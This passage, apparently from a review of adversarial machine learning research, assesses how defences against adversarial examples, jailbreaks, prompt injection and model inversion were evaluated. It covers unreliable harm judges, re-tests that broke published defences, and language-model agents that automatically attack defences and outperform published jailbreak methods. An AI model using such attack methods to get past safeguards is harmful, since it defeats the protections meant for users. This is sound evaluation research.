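Benchmarks have a good record in other parts of machine learning. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* says that statisticians wanted test sets locked away, while machine-learning researchers put them online for anyone to use. It says of these benchmarks, "They shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did." The experiment by Recht and colleagues supports this, because the ranking of classifiers hardly changed when they were tested on new images.

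Robust accuracy is less dependable than the scores on those benchmarks because it depends on how well the evaluator searches for errors. When a classifier labels 9,500 of 10,000 ordinary test images correctly, anyone can run it and get the same number, and a careless evaluation does not raise the score. A worse search does raise robust accuracy, and before 2020 the team that stood to gain from a high score usually carried out the search. The same competition that improved image recognition could therefore reward designers for failing to find errors. It took RobustBench to move at least part of the search to people other than the designers.

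### Image generation and ciphers

Carlini has argued that progress was poor, mainly by comparing it with progress in other fields. In his 2019 keynote talk, *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, he compared robustness with image generation, which had improved dramatically between 2014 and 2017. For robustness, he showed attack papers by Biggio and colleagues from 2013 and by Jacobsen and colleagues from 2019, both of which use altered handwritten digits as examples. He called the robustness pair "less impressive".

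By 2022 the contrast had grown. In *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini reminded his audience that a program could now draw a corgi in sunglasses riding a bicycle through Times Square, while the pictures illustrating robustness had scarcely changed. He said the difficulty of building defences could not be the only explanation.

Carlini's counterexample was the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher that scrambles data with a key shared by sender and receiver. Ciphers, like defences against adversarial examples, have to withstand the worst attack anyone can devise. By his account, cryptographers took less than six years to arrive at AES, which is "basically perfect". Robustness researchers had worked for more than six years and were still publishing defences that undergraduates could break.

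The comparison with image generation is the weaker of the two. People judge a generator by its typical output, and one that spoils one picture in fifty is still impressive. But a defence that errs on one perturbation in a billion has failed if an attacker can find that perturbation. Progress in the average case is therefore a poor guide to how fast the worst case should improve.

AES is a fairer comparison in that respect, but its designers had an easier task in others. They could choose any function that scrambles data and can be reversed with the key. They could also repeat the scrambling a few more times as a safety margin, which slowed the cipher only modestly. A classifier has to agree with what people see in photographs, which nobody can write down as a formula, and making it more robust has usually reduced its ordinary accuracy. The six years also understate the work that preceded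 AES. The United States had adopted an earlier standard cipher, DES, in 1977, and cryptographers had studied it for two decades before the competition that produced AES.

The comparison is more useful for what it suggests about institutions. Like adversarial training, and unlike a certified defence, AES has no mathematical proof that no attack exists. Cryptographers trust it because capable people have tried for years to break it and have failed. During the competition, teams attacked each other's designs, and even a partial break of an important cipher can make a cryptographer's reputation. By contrast, a defence at a machine-learning conference had typically been attacked only by its own designer before publication.

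### What the work produced

Carlini thought the field had made some progress. In the 2022 talk, he said that researchers had become very good at evaluating defences correctly if they tried hard. He was most surprised that certified robustness had become possible on ImageNet.

That result can support either side. The certificates of 2022 relied on a borrowed image generator, which could suggest that general progress in AI achieved more than the specialists did. Carlini jokingly matched six years of work on robust networks against "one diffusion model". But the generator only removed noise. The guarantee depended on a proof, from research on adversarial examples, that taking a vote over noisy copies of an image limits what an attacker can do. Similarly, the adversarial training records of 2023 and 2024 needed both generated images and a training method that specialists had developed.

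Whether the effort was wasted depends largely on what the research was for. Carlini distinguished three possible aims: making models more robust in general, robust to the worst attack, or robust to practical attacks.

Defences made real but slow progress against the worst attack in the norm ball, according to the RobustBench records. The evidence on general robustness is mixed, because adversarial training helps against many unforeseen attacks but general progress in computer vision has helped too. There is the least evidence of progress against practical attacks, though in 2022 Carlini still saw a chance of achieving this aim and asked for more attacks and defences on practical systems.

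In the 2019 keynote he had proposed measuring progress by what researchers learn instead of how much robustness they gain. By this measure a broken defence can be more valuable than a sound one. Researchers learned about gradient masking from the defences that failed in 2016. From the 2017 failures they learned how to choose an attack's objective and how adversarial examples transfer between models, and from the 2018 failures they learned how many forms obfuscated gradients can take. He put three question marks for 2019 and said that the field had learned less than he had hoped.

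A year later, Carlini found no deep new lesson in how the thirteen re-tested defences had failed. By his own standard, then, only some of the work was wasted. The first defences to fail in a given way were worth publishing and breaking. Later ones that failed for the same reason, after others had described the flaw and published tools for finding it, added little and took the time of designers, reviewers and attackers.

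Some of what researchers learned is about neural networks rather than defence. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered images slightly so that a network assigned them to different classes, labelled each image with its new class, and trained a new network on the result. Almost all the labels looked wrong to a person, but the new network classified ordinary, unaltered photographs far better than chance. So at least some of the faint patterns in adversarial examples are real regularities in the data that people do not notice. This explains the puzzle of Szegedy and colleagues much better than anyone could in 2013. The finding came from work on small perturbations and would have been hard to obtain with altered stop signs.

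### Evidence that could settle the question

Calling the effort wasted implies that the same people could have achieved more by doing something else. Writing about benchmarks in general, Dehghani and colleagues ask how much progress the same time, computation and talent would have brought in a different class of models, but they offer no estimate. Koch and Peterson call it "unanswerable" whether a field with one dominant approach builds knowledge better or worse than one that explores freely. Research on adversarial examples can't be compared with a second field that started in 2014 with realistic attackers and equal funding, because there wasn't one.

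Researchers could measure parts of this question, however. ICLR makes its reviews and rejected submissions public, so they could draw a random sample of accepted and rejected defences from the same year and attack them all with equal effort. If acceptance favours weak tests, as in the selection example, the accepted defences should lose more of their reported accuracy. In that invented case, accepted defences lost 39 points and rejected ones lost 18. If the two groups lose about the same, reviewers were at least not making matters worse. Such a sample would also give the first fair estimate of how far the average defence's reported robustness exceeds its actual robustness. The existing re-tests can't provide this because they mostly targeted well-known or prominently published papers.

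The main obstacle is old code. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues narrowed the 1,652 papers to 211 that certainly proposed defences, had published code and differed enough to be worth testing separately. They got the defences from only 46 of these papers to run. Most of the others needed outdated software or lacked instructions, and Carlini and colleagues do not suggest that the papers were wrong. But nobody can re-test or build on a defence that nobody can run, so a count of such papers would be evidence about whether the effort was wasted.

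Attacking defences may come to require less human effort. Carlini and colleagues had language models attack defences automatically, and in early 2025 their best agent on published code broke 21% of 51 implementations. A different agent broke 75% of a set of defences that others had rewritten to be easy to study. These figures do not estimate how many defences are sound, since a defence that an agent fails to break may still be weak. Some of the implementations were also simplified, so breaking one does not conclusively prove that the original is broken. But an agent that matched a skilled human attacker could test hundreds of defences, including the many that researchers would not write an attack paper about.

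Companies' records would be more useful than new experiments for determining whether the research helped against practical attacks. Researchers would need a list of content filters, malware detectors and other products that use a method from this literature, and data on successful attacks before and after each product adopted it. Apruzzese and colleagues' study of phishing pages shows that such records exist and that researchers can sometimes access them.

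## 2023–2026: The same evaluation problem in language models and privacy

From about 2023, much of the research on attacks and defences moved from image classifiers to large language models, which answer in free text. Many of these studies concern jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce harmful content its safeguards should block. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr warned that another decade of such work might bring no meaningful progress. They argued that researchers had struggled for ten years with a problem that had exact rules, and had now moved on to problems without them. Carlini and Tramèr had previously broken many of the image defences.

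### No budget and no exact goal

Researchers limited changes to images so that the original label stayed valid. Jailbreaks have no original input to compare against, and the model should never give certain answers whatever the user types, so any input is allowed in principle. Researchers still need to exclude some inputs, because a model that repeats a harmful sentence on request has produced harmful text without revealing a new weakness, but they have not agreed on which ones.

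Some researchers go further and let the attacker retrain the model. This test would make no sense for an image classifier, because anyone who can retrain a classifier can make it inaccurate.

The goal is also vague, because people disagree about which answers are harmful, whereas anyone can check whether a classifier's label is wrong. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) points to benchmarks that count copyright violations as security failures. Some developers never trained their models to avoid reproducing existing text, so a model can fail these benchmarks while doing what its developer intended.

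Searching for attacks is also harder. With images, an attacker can use a gradient to work out how to change a pixel slightly, but text consists of tokens (words or pieces of words), which can't be changed slightly. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible sequences of 20 tokens. The attacker also has no exact loss to maximise, and usually maximises a measurable substitute, such as the probability that the answer begins by agreeing to help. In early 2025, people working by hand still found better attacks than programs did.

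This deprives evaluators of a useful check. An attack that can change an image without limit should always succeed, so a failure exposed gradient masking. Automated attacks on language models have no such limit, yet Schwinn and colleagues note that they typically succeed on considerably fewer than 100% of requests, even when the model has no defence. Evaluators therefore learn little about why an attack failed.

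Rando and colleagues compared six research areas by the difficulties each one faces.

| Research area | Defining success | Limiting the attack | Delimiting the data | Searching for attacks | Principled defences | Measuring harm and usefulness | Reproducing results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Models that resist harmful retraining | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
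| Poisoned training data and backdoors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt injection (hostile instructions in material the model reads) | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Membership inference (was this item in the training data?) | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | – | Yes |
| Unlearning (removing knowledge from a model) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |

These entries are the researchers' judgements, backed by a short case study of each area. Membership inference has the fewest difficulties, but they are serious. Researchers can retrain a small image classifier without one picture and see what changes. They can't do this with a language model that costs millions of dollars to train, and they seldom know what it was trained on. A model may know the plot of a Harry Potter novel from reviews and fan discussions without having seen the book. Some studies used texts collected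 after the training data as examples the model had not seen. Those texts differ from the training data in other ways, so an attack can appear to detect membership when it is only detecting those differences.

### From refusal phrases to judges

Early jailbreak studies used a crude proxy for harm, counting an attack as successful if the answer contained no stock refusal, such as "I cannot help with that". *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that existing evaluation methods greatly overstated success compared with human judgement. One reason was that jailbreaks that got past a model's safety training tended to make the model less capable, so its answers were often useless. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) also found that matching refusal phrases correlated poorly with human judgement.

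The size of the error depends on the attack. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small language models with 50 harmful requests and scored the answers in three ways. The average success rate across all attacks and models was 68.3% with phrase matching, 20.0% with a trained classifier and 26.8% with a language model that followed written scoring instructions.

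An attack that translates requests into less common languages ranked first of the eight attacks by phrase matching, with 96.0%, and last by the language model's scores, with 2.7%. On one of the target models, 31 of the 50 final answers only translated the request back into English. They contained no refusal, so phrase matching counted them as successes. The classifier scored the translation attack higher than the language model did, at 62.7%, but scored another attack lower, at 0% compared with the language model's 37.3%.

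The number of attempts affects the measured success rate as much as the scoring method does. One of the three models gave no harmful answers under any of the three scoring methods when asked each of the 50 requests once without a jailbreak. When Nguyen and colleagues asked it each question 100 times, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose to 100% by phrase matching, 50% by the language model's scores and about 42% by an informal reading by hand. The experiments covered only small models, and the researchers did not repeat them to see how much the results vary.

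Published comparisons have sometimes given one method more attempts than another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe a 2023 paper that reported 89% success for its own method, with 392 attempts per request, and 31% for a rival, with one attempt. If a single answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 independent answers have a 98% chance of including at least one harmful answer, so the two figures can't show which method is better.

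### How accurate the judges are

Most researchers now use a judge, a language model that reads the request and the answer and decides whether the attack succeeded. Unlike phrase matching, the judge can recognise a useless answer, but it also makes mistakes.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four automated judges with the majority vote of three people on 596 answers. HarmBench's purpose-built classifier found 97.4% of the harmful answers, and 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful. The other three judges were general-purpose models. They were right 81% to 94% of the time when they flagged an answer, but found only 5.9%, 17.4% and 64.8% of the harmful answers. Gao did not tune their instructions, which may explain part of the gap. In a small comparison in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), four judges agreed with human labels in 69% to 90% of cases.

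A much larger study, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026), was less encouraging. It collected 6,642 human labels for answers from four models under several attacks. An automatic judge had already flagged every answer as harmful, but people agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. Four other judges then assessed equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers from this collection. Their accuracy was close to 50% on average, about the same as guessing. Combining several judges did not help much, because they were often unanimous and wrong.

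The HarmBench classifier was 90% accurate in Gao's test but close to chance in the larger study, probably largely because the two tests used different kinds of answers. Gao's came from the classifier's own validation data. The larger study excluded every answer that its first judge had labelled safe, including the obvious refusals that any judge gets right. Its figures therefore understate judges' accuracy across all answers, but they do measure accuracy on the answers that produce a high reported success rate.

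Attacks with many attempts benefit most from a judge's errors. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and an attack counts as successful if the judge flags any one of 100 answers. A model that never says anything harmful would then have a measured attack success rate of

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

if the errors are independent. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that looked strongest relied on sampling many answers. After a correction for false alarms, it was the weakest.

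A judge can also make one model look safer than another. Chouldechova and colleagues express the expected success rate for single attempts as

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful answers the judge flags, and FPR the share of harmless answers it flags. In their example, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On the first system, the judge flags 76% of harmful answers and 16% of harmless ones, which gives a measured success rate of 46%. On the second, it flags 90% and 30%, which gives 60%. The second system looks less safe, although the two are equally safe.

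### A defence that uses the judge that scores it

Many defences also contain a judge, which checks each answer before the user sees it and withholds any it classifies as harmful. Rando and colleagues point out that if this judge is the same model that scores the benchmark, the defence will score as perfectly safe by definition, because the judge has already withheld every answer that would count against it.

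Gao's results show how little a safety score means when the defence and the evaluator use the same judge. They imply that people labelled about 270 of the 596 answers harmful and the rest harmless. Suppose a defence filters these answers with one of Gao's four judges, and an evaluator scores the output with the same judge, counting withheld answers as safe. Because the judge gives the same verdict both times, the defence would get a perfect score even if the judge missed many of the harmful answers.

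| Judge used twice | Harmful answers withheld | Harmful answers let through | Harmless answers withheld | Measured attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 263 | 7 | 52 | 0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 175 | 95 | 41 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 | 223 | 3 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 | 254 | 2 | 0% |

All four defences score 0%, although the last one lets through 94% of the harmful answers. It also withholds the fewest harmless answers, so it would rank first on a benchmark that measured both safety and usefulness.

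This differs from gradient masking, where a better attack lowers the measured robustness. Here a better attack would produce more harmful answers that the judge misses, and the score would stay at 0%. Only a different scorer can reveal the problem. JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, therefore bars attacks and defences from using its judge, according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025). The rule helps, but a filter built on a different model can still miss the same harmful answers as the judge. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, when all the other judges were wrong about an answer, the remaining one was usually wrong too.

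*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes a related flaw involving the text a defence can read during the test. With the same attack, requests, defence and judge, that text alone determined whether the defence had a statistically significant benefit in three of four settings or in none. A stronger attack would not have exposed this error either.

### Re-tests of published defences

Weak attacks have also remained a problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. They checked the successful attacks by hand, so a faulty judge does not explain the result.

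The outcome resembles those of the 2018 and 2020 re-tests of image defences. As in 2020, the researchers chose which defences to test, so the result is not a failure rate for the whole field. Schwinn and colleagues had predicted in February 2025 that such re-tests would become rare, because language models are expensive to run and attacking them takes a lot of human effort. Researchers did this one anyway, but the expense and effort may still limit who can do such work, since the 14 researchers included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

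### Simpler problems or real attackers

Researchers disagree about the remedy. Rando and colleagues want each paper to state whether it studies attacks to find weaknesses in real systems or to understand attacks scientifically, and they accept both reasons. Demonstrating an attack on a real system can be valuable even if nobody can define harm exactly. For scientific work, they recommend narrow, formal problems like the l_p problem. Their best argument is that researchers who can't solve a precisely stated problem have little hope of solving a vague one that contains it.

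Schwinn and colleagues propose specific problems of this kind. In one, the attacker tries to make a model use slurs, which a program can detect far more easily than harm in general. In another, a developer trains a model to keep a key secret unless the input contains a hidden trigger. This guarantees that a successful input exists, and evaluators don't need a judge to recognise the key. Evaluators of image defences used a similar idea in 2022, planting an adversarial example to see whether an attack would find it.

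Rando and colleagues also set out the opposing view, that unlimited attackers are the right problem to study and researchers are finally working on it. On this view, the l_p ball was always a simplification, useful because it was hard enough to drive progress and because robustness inside it was necessary for real security. Researchers could invent an equivalent for text, such as a limit on how many words the attacker may add, but most have chosen to study attackers who can write anything. Progress may look slower only because researchers have moved from the simplified problem to the real one.

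The strongest evidence for this view is the record of the image defences, which often failed when attackers changed colours or added snow instead of staying within the norm ball. Something similar has already happened with language models. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that people found simple rewordings that got past most leading models and that automated attacks had missed. Researchers working only on a simplified problem would probably not have found them. Companies also surround their models with filters and monitor how users behave, so a test of the model alone leaves out much of the defence. Detectors of faint changes to images mostly failed, but some of the companies' filters have worked well in practice, perhaps because a program can examine what a text means.

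Schwinn and colleagues assume that automated attacks on language models are weak mainly because of poor search algorithms, which researchers could improve by testing them against any clear target, including a hidden key. If the best attacks depend instead on human insight into how a model responds to different wordings, success at finding keys may not carry over to jailbreaks. Researchers could test this by checking whether the attacks that find the most keys also work best on ordinary models, with people judging the answers.

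The history of image defences suggests that simplified problems are useful for testing attacks. Because the rules were exact, researchers could show that a claimed accuracy of 80% was at most 30%. Such a correction is impossible if two evaluators can't agree on what counts as a success. The same history also suggests that results on simplified problems shouldn't be treated as a measure of protection. For example, a language model that keeps its key secret might still give harmful answers.

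### Reconstructing faces from a classifier

Privacy research on image classifiers avoids many of the difficulties found with language models, because attackers can still use gradients and have a fairly precise goal. Yet defences in this field also became overfitted to a fixed test.

In a model inversion attack, an attacker tries to recover training data from a trained model. The model is usually a classifier that recognises people in photographs. The attacker knows its internals and has an image generator trained on other people's faces. The attacker uses the classifier's gradients to adjust the generator's input until the classifier identifies the generated face as a particular person with high confidence. If this works, the face resembles someone in the private training set. Leakage is measured as the share of reconstructed faces that a separate classifier, the evaluator, identifies as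 the intended person.

Researchers often tested defences with one attack at its published settings, even when the defence changed the gradients that the attack follows. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) kept the models and generator fixed and varied the attack. They ran the standard attack and two variants on classifiers trained in 13 ways, with two network designs and two sets of celebrity photographs (FaceScrub and CelebA), for a total of 156 combinations. Both variants took steps ten times larger than the standard attack's and used a different loss.

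Changing the loss addresses a problem similar to the flaw in defensive distillation. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the intended person's logit is p − 1, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to that person. The gradient vanishes as p approaches 1, so the attack stalls once the classifier is confident. One of the variants makes the gradient about p − 1.05, which is still about −0.05 when p reaches 1. The standard attack has its own loss to avoid the stall, but a defence can obstruct that loss in other ways.

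The table shows leakage on FaceScrub for one of the two network designs. The last column gives the highest result among the three attacks.

| Training method | Standard attack | Strongest of three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| BiDO | 75.4% | 87.6% |
| RoLSS | 47.4% | 63.1% |
| MIDRE | 45.6% | 70.4% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| MID | 39.1% | 59.0% |
| RoLSS-SSF | 34.3% | 49.2% |
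| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% |

For this network design, leakage rose in 25 of the 26 combinations of training method and dataset. The exception used a training method designed as a research tool to sacrifice robustness to adversarial examples and show how much privacy this gains. On FaceScrub, leakage grew by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59.

NegLS, which makes the classifier systematically overconfident, fell from first to fifth among the eight defences in the table. Its designers had tried a larger step size and the cross-entropy loss separately, but not together. On CelebA its leakage hardly changed, rising from 34.0% to 35.9%, so the standard test was not equally misleading on every dataset. On FaceScrub, all eight defences still leaked less than the undefended model under the strongest attack, though several helped much less than they had seemed to. On CelebA, MID leaked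 more than the undefended model, at 78.1% against 69.5%. All these figures are lower bounds on what an attacker could recover.

The choice of evaluator affects measured privacy leakage, just as the choice of judge affects measured results for language models. Smith and colleagues scored the same reconstructed faces with a second evaluator that had undergone adversarial training. Measured leakage rose from 43.0% to 90.1% for one adversarially trained classifier and fell from 82.3% to 46.3% for the undefended classifier. Adversarial training therefore appears to protect the people in the training photographs under the usual evaluator but to expose them under the second. Smith and colleagues treat neither evaluator as ground truth. Asking people whether they recognise the faces would be a more direct test.

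The fixed test had also obscured a link between robustness and leakage. Researchers had earlier found that classifiers more robust to adversarial examples leaked more, but they thought this would not hold for defences that interfere with gradients. Smith and colleagues fitted the relationship on 16 classifiers and used it to predict leakage for 32 others. With the standard attack and evaluator, the fit on those 32 was 0.598, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With the stronger attacks and the adversarially trained evaluator, it was 0.740. The experiments covered only faces and a well-equipped attacker, but they suggest that greater robustness to small perturbations can mean less privacy, which robust accuracy does not measure.

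## 2018–2026: Practices meant to reduce overfitting and how they have fared

Since 2018, researchers have proposed or tried about ten practices that could make results on defences more trustworthy. They range from a clearer statement of purpose in a paper's introduction to software agents that attack defences without human help. Most narrow only one of the three gaps.

### Naming a real attacker

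To narrow the threat-model gap, Gilmer and colleagues in 2018 asked researchers who claim to improve security to name at least one real system and describe what its attackers can do. They asked researchers who study small perturbations for other reasons to state those reasons instead.

Their example of good practice was a paper on spam filters by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley. The filter in that paper still made errors in the worst case, but it could cope with a trick that spammers were using at the time, which was to misspell the words that filters looked for.

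Naming an attacker determines other parts of the experiment. The designer of a filter for obscene pictures has to assume that a troll can start from any obscene picture, not just one random test image. If the defence raises the error rate on unmodified inputs, the designer has to explain why the application can tolerate that. In spam filtering, for example, losing an important email is worse than letting an advertisement through.

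It also matters whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacker commits to a method before the defence exists, the resulting inputs have a fixed pattern, and the defender can train on samples of them. Carlini and Wagner had broken ten detectors by adapting their attacks to each one. Gilmer and colleagues point out that such detectors might still be useful when the defender can respond to known attacks, and that clearer rules might have avoided some of the dispute.

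Studying a whole system may also show that the classifier is the wrong place to defend it. A home assistant could counter hidden voice commands by notifying its owner whenever it receives a command. The iPhone's face unlock makes some attacks harder by combining a photograph of the face with a depth map and a heat map.

The advice seems to have spread slowly. Apruzzese and colleagues found that only a fifth of the security papers they reviewed from 2019 to 2021 tested a real system. In 2025 Rando and colleagues were still asking authors to state whether they were studying real vulnerabilities or trying to understand attacks scientifically. They added that reviewers should judge each paper by its stated purpose.

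Experiments on real systems are harder to reproduce. Companies often patch a language model as soon as someone publishes an attack on it, and seldom announce the change, so other researchers can't repeat the experiment.

A statement of purpose is also easy to fake. An author can introduce a paper with an attacker who alters stop signs and then run the usual l_infinity test. To check whether the named attacker influenced the work, reviewers could ask whether the experiment would have been different if the introduction had named another one.

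### Holding out whole families of changes

Gilmer and colleagues also proposed a test for defences against attackers who may change an image in any way that keeps its content. Researchers would collect families of such changes, leave at least one family out of training, and test on it. The test leaves out a whole family because success on distortions seen in training is poor evidence of success on others. Gilmer and colleagues gave the example of CAPTCHAs, the distorted-text puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Neural networks trained on these puzzles can read the text better than people.

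Testing on random held-out changes produces an ordinary test score, with no need to search for a worst case, so a poor search can't inflate the score. Gilmer and colleagues considered this more reliable than measuring worst-case accuracy, though still limited. Random changes cause fewer errors than optimised ones, so a network that copes with random fog may fail on fog designed by an attacker.

Held-out attacks have exposed benchmark overfitting. Kang and colleagues used optimised snow, fog and warping to show that raising the l_infinity training budget from 4 to 16 improved the usual score but lowered robustness to other attacks. There is less evidence that holding out attacks works as a rule for designers, because the rule relies on them not to use the public test attacks while developing a defence.

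Testing a finished network on an extra family takes little compute, but a full rotation takes much more, because with eight families a designer would have to train eight networks, leaving a different family out each time.

A designer can also overfit to a held-out family without training on it. For example, someone could train ten versions of a defence without snow, then use their scores on snow to choose which one to publish. An organiser could guard against this by keeping some families secret and running the tests centrally, much as DARPA tested speech recognisers on unseen recordings. Each published score would still reveal a little about the secret families, so the organiser would have to replace them from time to time.

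The families also have to differ enough. For example, l_2 noise is too similar to l_infinity noise to be a useful test of a network trained on l_infinity noise.

### Contests and bounties

In a contest, the people testing a defence gain from breaking it. This mainly addresses the attack-strength gap, because the rules usually fix what the attacker may do.

Mądry and colleagues invited others to attack their MNIST network in 2017. A year later, according to Gilmer and colleagues, nobody had broken it under the l_infinity rules despite many attempts. This was better evidence of robustness than the designers' own tests could provide. But entrants had no reason to try attacks outside the rules, and when Gilmer and colleagues altered the background of the digits, the network's accuracy fell to 0%.

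Failed attacks in a contest are stronger evidence that a defence is robust when more teams tried and their methods differed more. If a successful attack exists and each of ten teams has an independent 20% chance of finding it, the chance that all ten miss it is about 11%. If all ten run the same projected gradient descent code, they will probably succeed or fail together, so the other nine attempts add very little evidence.

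The Unrestricted Adversarial Examples contest, which Tom Brown, Carlini, Goodfellow and others announced in 2018, did not restrict attacks to a norm ball. Defenders were to submit classifiers that told birds from bicycles, and attackers could use any picture that was unambiguously one or the other. A defence failed if it made a confident mistake. The rules also required it to answer on most ordinary pictures, so that it could not avoid mistakes by refusing to answer. The contest addressed the threat-model gap directly, though telling birds from bicycles is no closer than classifying CIFAR-10 images to a task that needs protection from attackers.

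The contest does not seem to have changed the direction of research. In 2025, Rando and colleagues, two of whom worked on defences throughout this period, cite the contest's paper as an example of work on unrestricted attacks but report no result from it. They write that the vast majority of research continued to study perturbations within a norm ball.

Contests have been more informative for language models. As part of their 2025 re-test, Nasr and colleagues held a public competition with more than 500 participants, who together got past every defence in it. They explain that people matter more here than with images because the best attacks in most of computer security come from human ingenuity, except where finding one is a simple search problem, as in guessing passwords. Defences against small image perturbations turned out to be such an exception, and algorithms that needed little computation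 broke them far more effectively than any person could. Contests are therefore most useful where automatic search works poorly.

Contest organisers have to pay prizes and check entries, and they may reward the wrong thing, as happened in the 2021 phishing contest, where they counted queries instead of human effort.

### Tests of the attacks themselves

AttackBench tests whether well-known attacks from public libraries work as published, which evaluators who run them may take for granted. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark, which covers 102 attacks on nine networks trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Every attack gets the same number of passes through the network, so none can score higher simply by running longer.

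For each image, AttackBench records the smallest change with which an attack succeeds. These sizes give a curve of robust accuracy against the perturbation budget, and a stronger attack has a lower curve. The benchmark also draws the curve that results from using the best attack on each image. An attack's score, its optimality, measures how close it comes to that combined curve:

optimality = (A × ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (A × ε₀ − area under the combined curve)

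A is the accuracy without an attack, and ε₀ is the budget at which the combined curve reaches zero. Suppose A is 0.9 and ε₀ is 10, so that A × ε₀ is 9, and the area under the combined curve is 3. An attack with an area of 3.6 then has an optimality of (9 − 3.6)/(9 − 3), or 90%. A much weaker attack, with an area of 7.4, has an optimality of about 27%.

Auto-PGD, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 when run from the AdvLib library and 26% when run from the ART library. Cinà and colleagues trace such differences to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. Other attacks crashed under certain conditions or numbered the labels incorrectly. An evaluator could therefore unintentionally overestimate a defence by a wide margin because of the library they used.

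Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, extended the method from single attacks to combinations. Their program starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives more passes to whichever attack improves the result most per pass. On 12 of 13 defences not used to choose the attacks, the l_2 combination equalled or beat AutoAttack with 4,000 passes, compared with up to 7,566 for AutoAttack. With higher pass limits, the combinations equalled or beat AutoAttack on all 13 defences under l_1 and on 10 under l_infinity.

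Scionis and colleagues found that the ranking of defences depends heavily on the perturbation budget, ε. When they varied ε beyond the value RobustBench uses, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places under l_2, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places under l_infinity. They therefore rank defences by their whole curve across values of ε. This prevents designers from tuning a defence to one value of ε, but it gives weight to large budgets, where an attack may change what the picture shows.

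Both projects compare attacks with other known attacks, so a high optimality score does not mean that an attack is close to the true worst case. If a defence masks its gradients so well that every attack in the collection does badly, the least bad one will still get a high score. The 2022 test that plants an adversarial example avoids this problem because the evaluator knows that a successful attack exists. AttackBench is better suited to finding broken tools, and neither method replaces an attack designed for the specific defence.

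### Agents that attack defences

Outsiders have re-tested few defences because designing an attack against one takes expert time. Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench in March 2025 to measure whether language models could design these attacks. It contains 51 implementations of published defences and 24 exercises from a Google self-study course, which present known defences in clean, simple code.

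The agent receives the defence's code, a working version of the classifier and 1,000 images, and may also see the paper. It must return altered copies of the images within the usual limit on changes, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet or 0.3 for MNIST. A program then measures the classifier's accuracy on these copies. An attack counts as successful if it at least halves the original accuracy. Returning the images unchanged leaves an average accuracy of 85.8%.

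General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so Carlini and colleagues divided the task into four steps. The agent first gets the classifier to run, then makes it possible to compute gradients through it, then tries the fast gradient sign method, and finally applies that method repeatedly. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed these steps on 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 published implementations, respectively, for a final success rate of 21%.

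Many failures came from ordinary programming difficulties. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of the machine-learning library TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that version did not have. Other failures showed a poor understanding of the attack. In one case, the agent couldn't compute a gradient, so it used the sum of the pixels instead. Giving the models the defence's paper or a published attack on the defence did not help.

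These scores are now out of date. By July 2025 Carlini and colleagues had reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published implementations and that several agents together broke 37%. The public log, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, ends with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models should do much better, since many of the early failures were programming errors. When the benchmark appeared, scores on a test of repairing real software had risen from 4% to 55% in under a year.

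*Claudini* (2026) supports this with results on a related task. Agents received a library of existing attacks on language models, the results of those attacks and a program for testing new ones. They proposed, tested and revised attacks without human help, and their best methods outperformed all of the more than 30 published ones on jailbreaks and prompt injections. They did significantly worse when they started without the library, so their success depended partly on attacks that people had already published.

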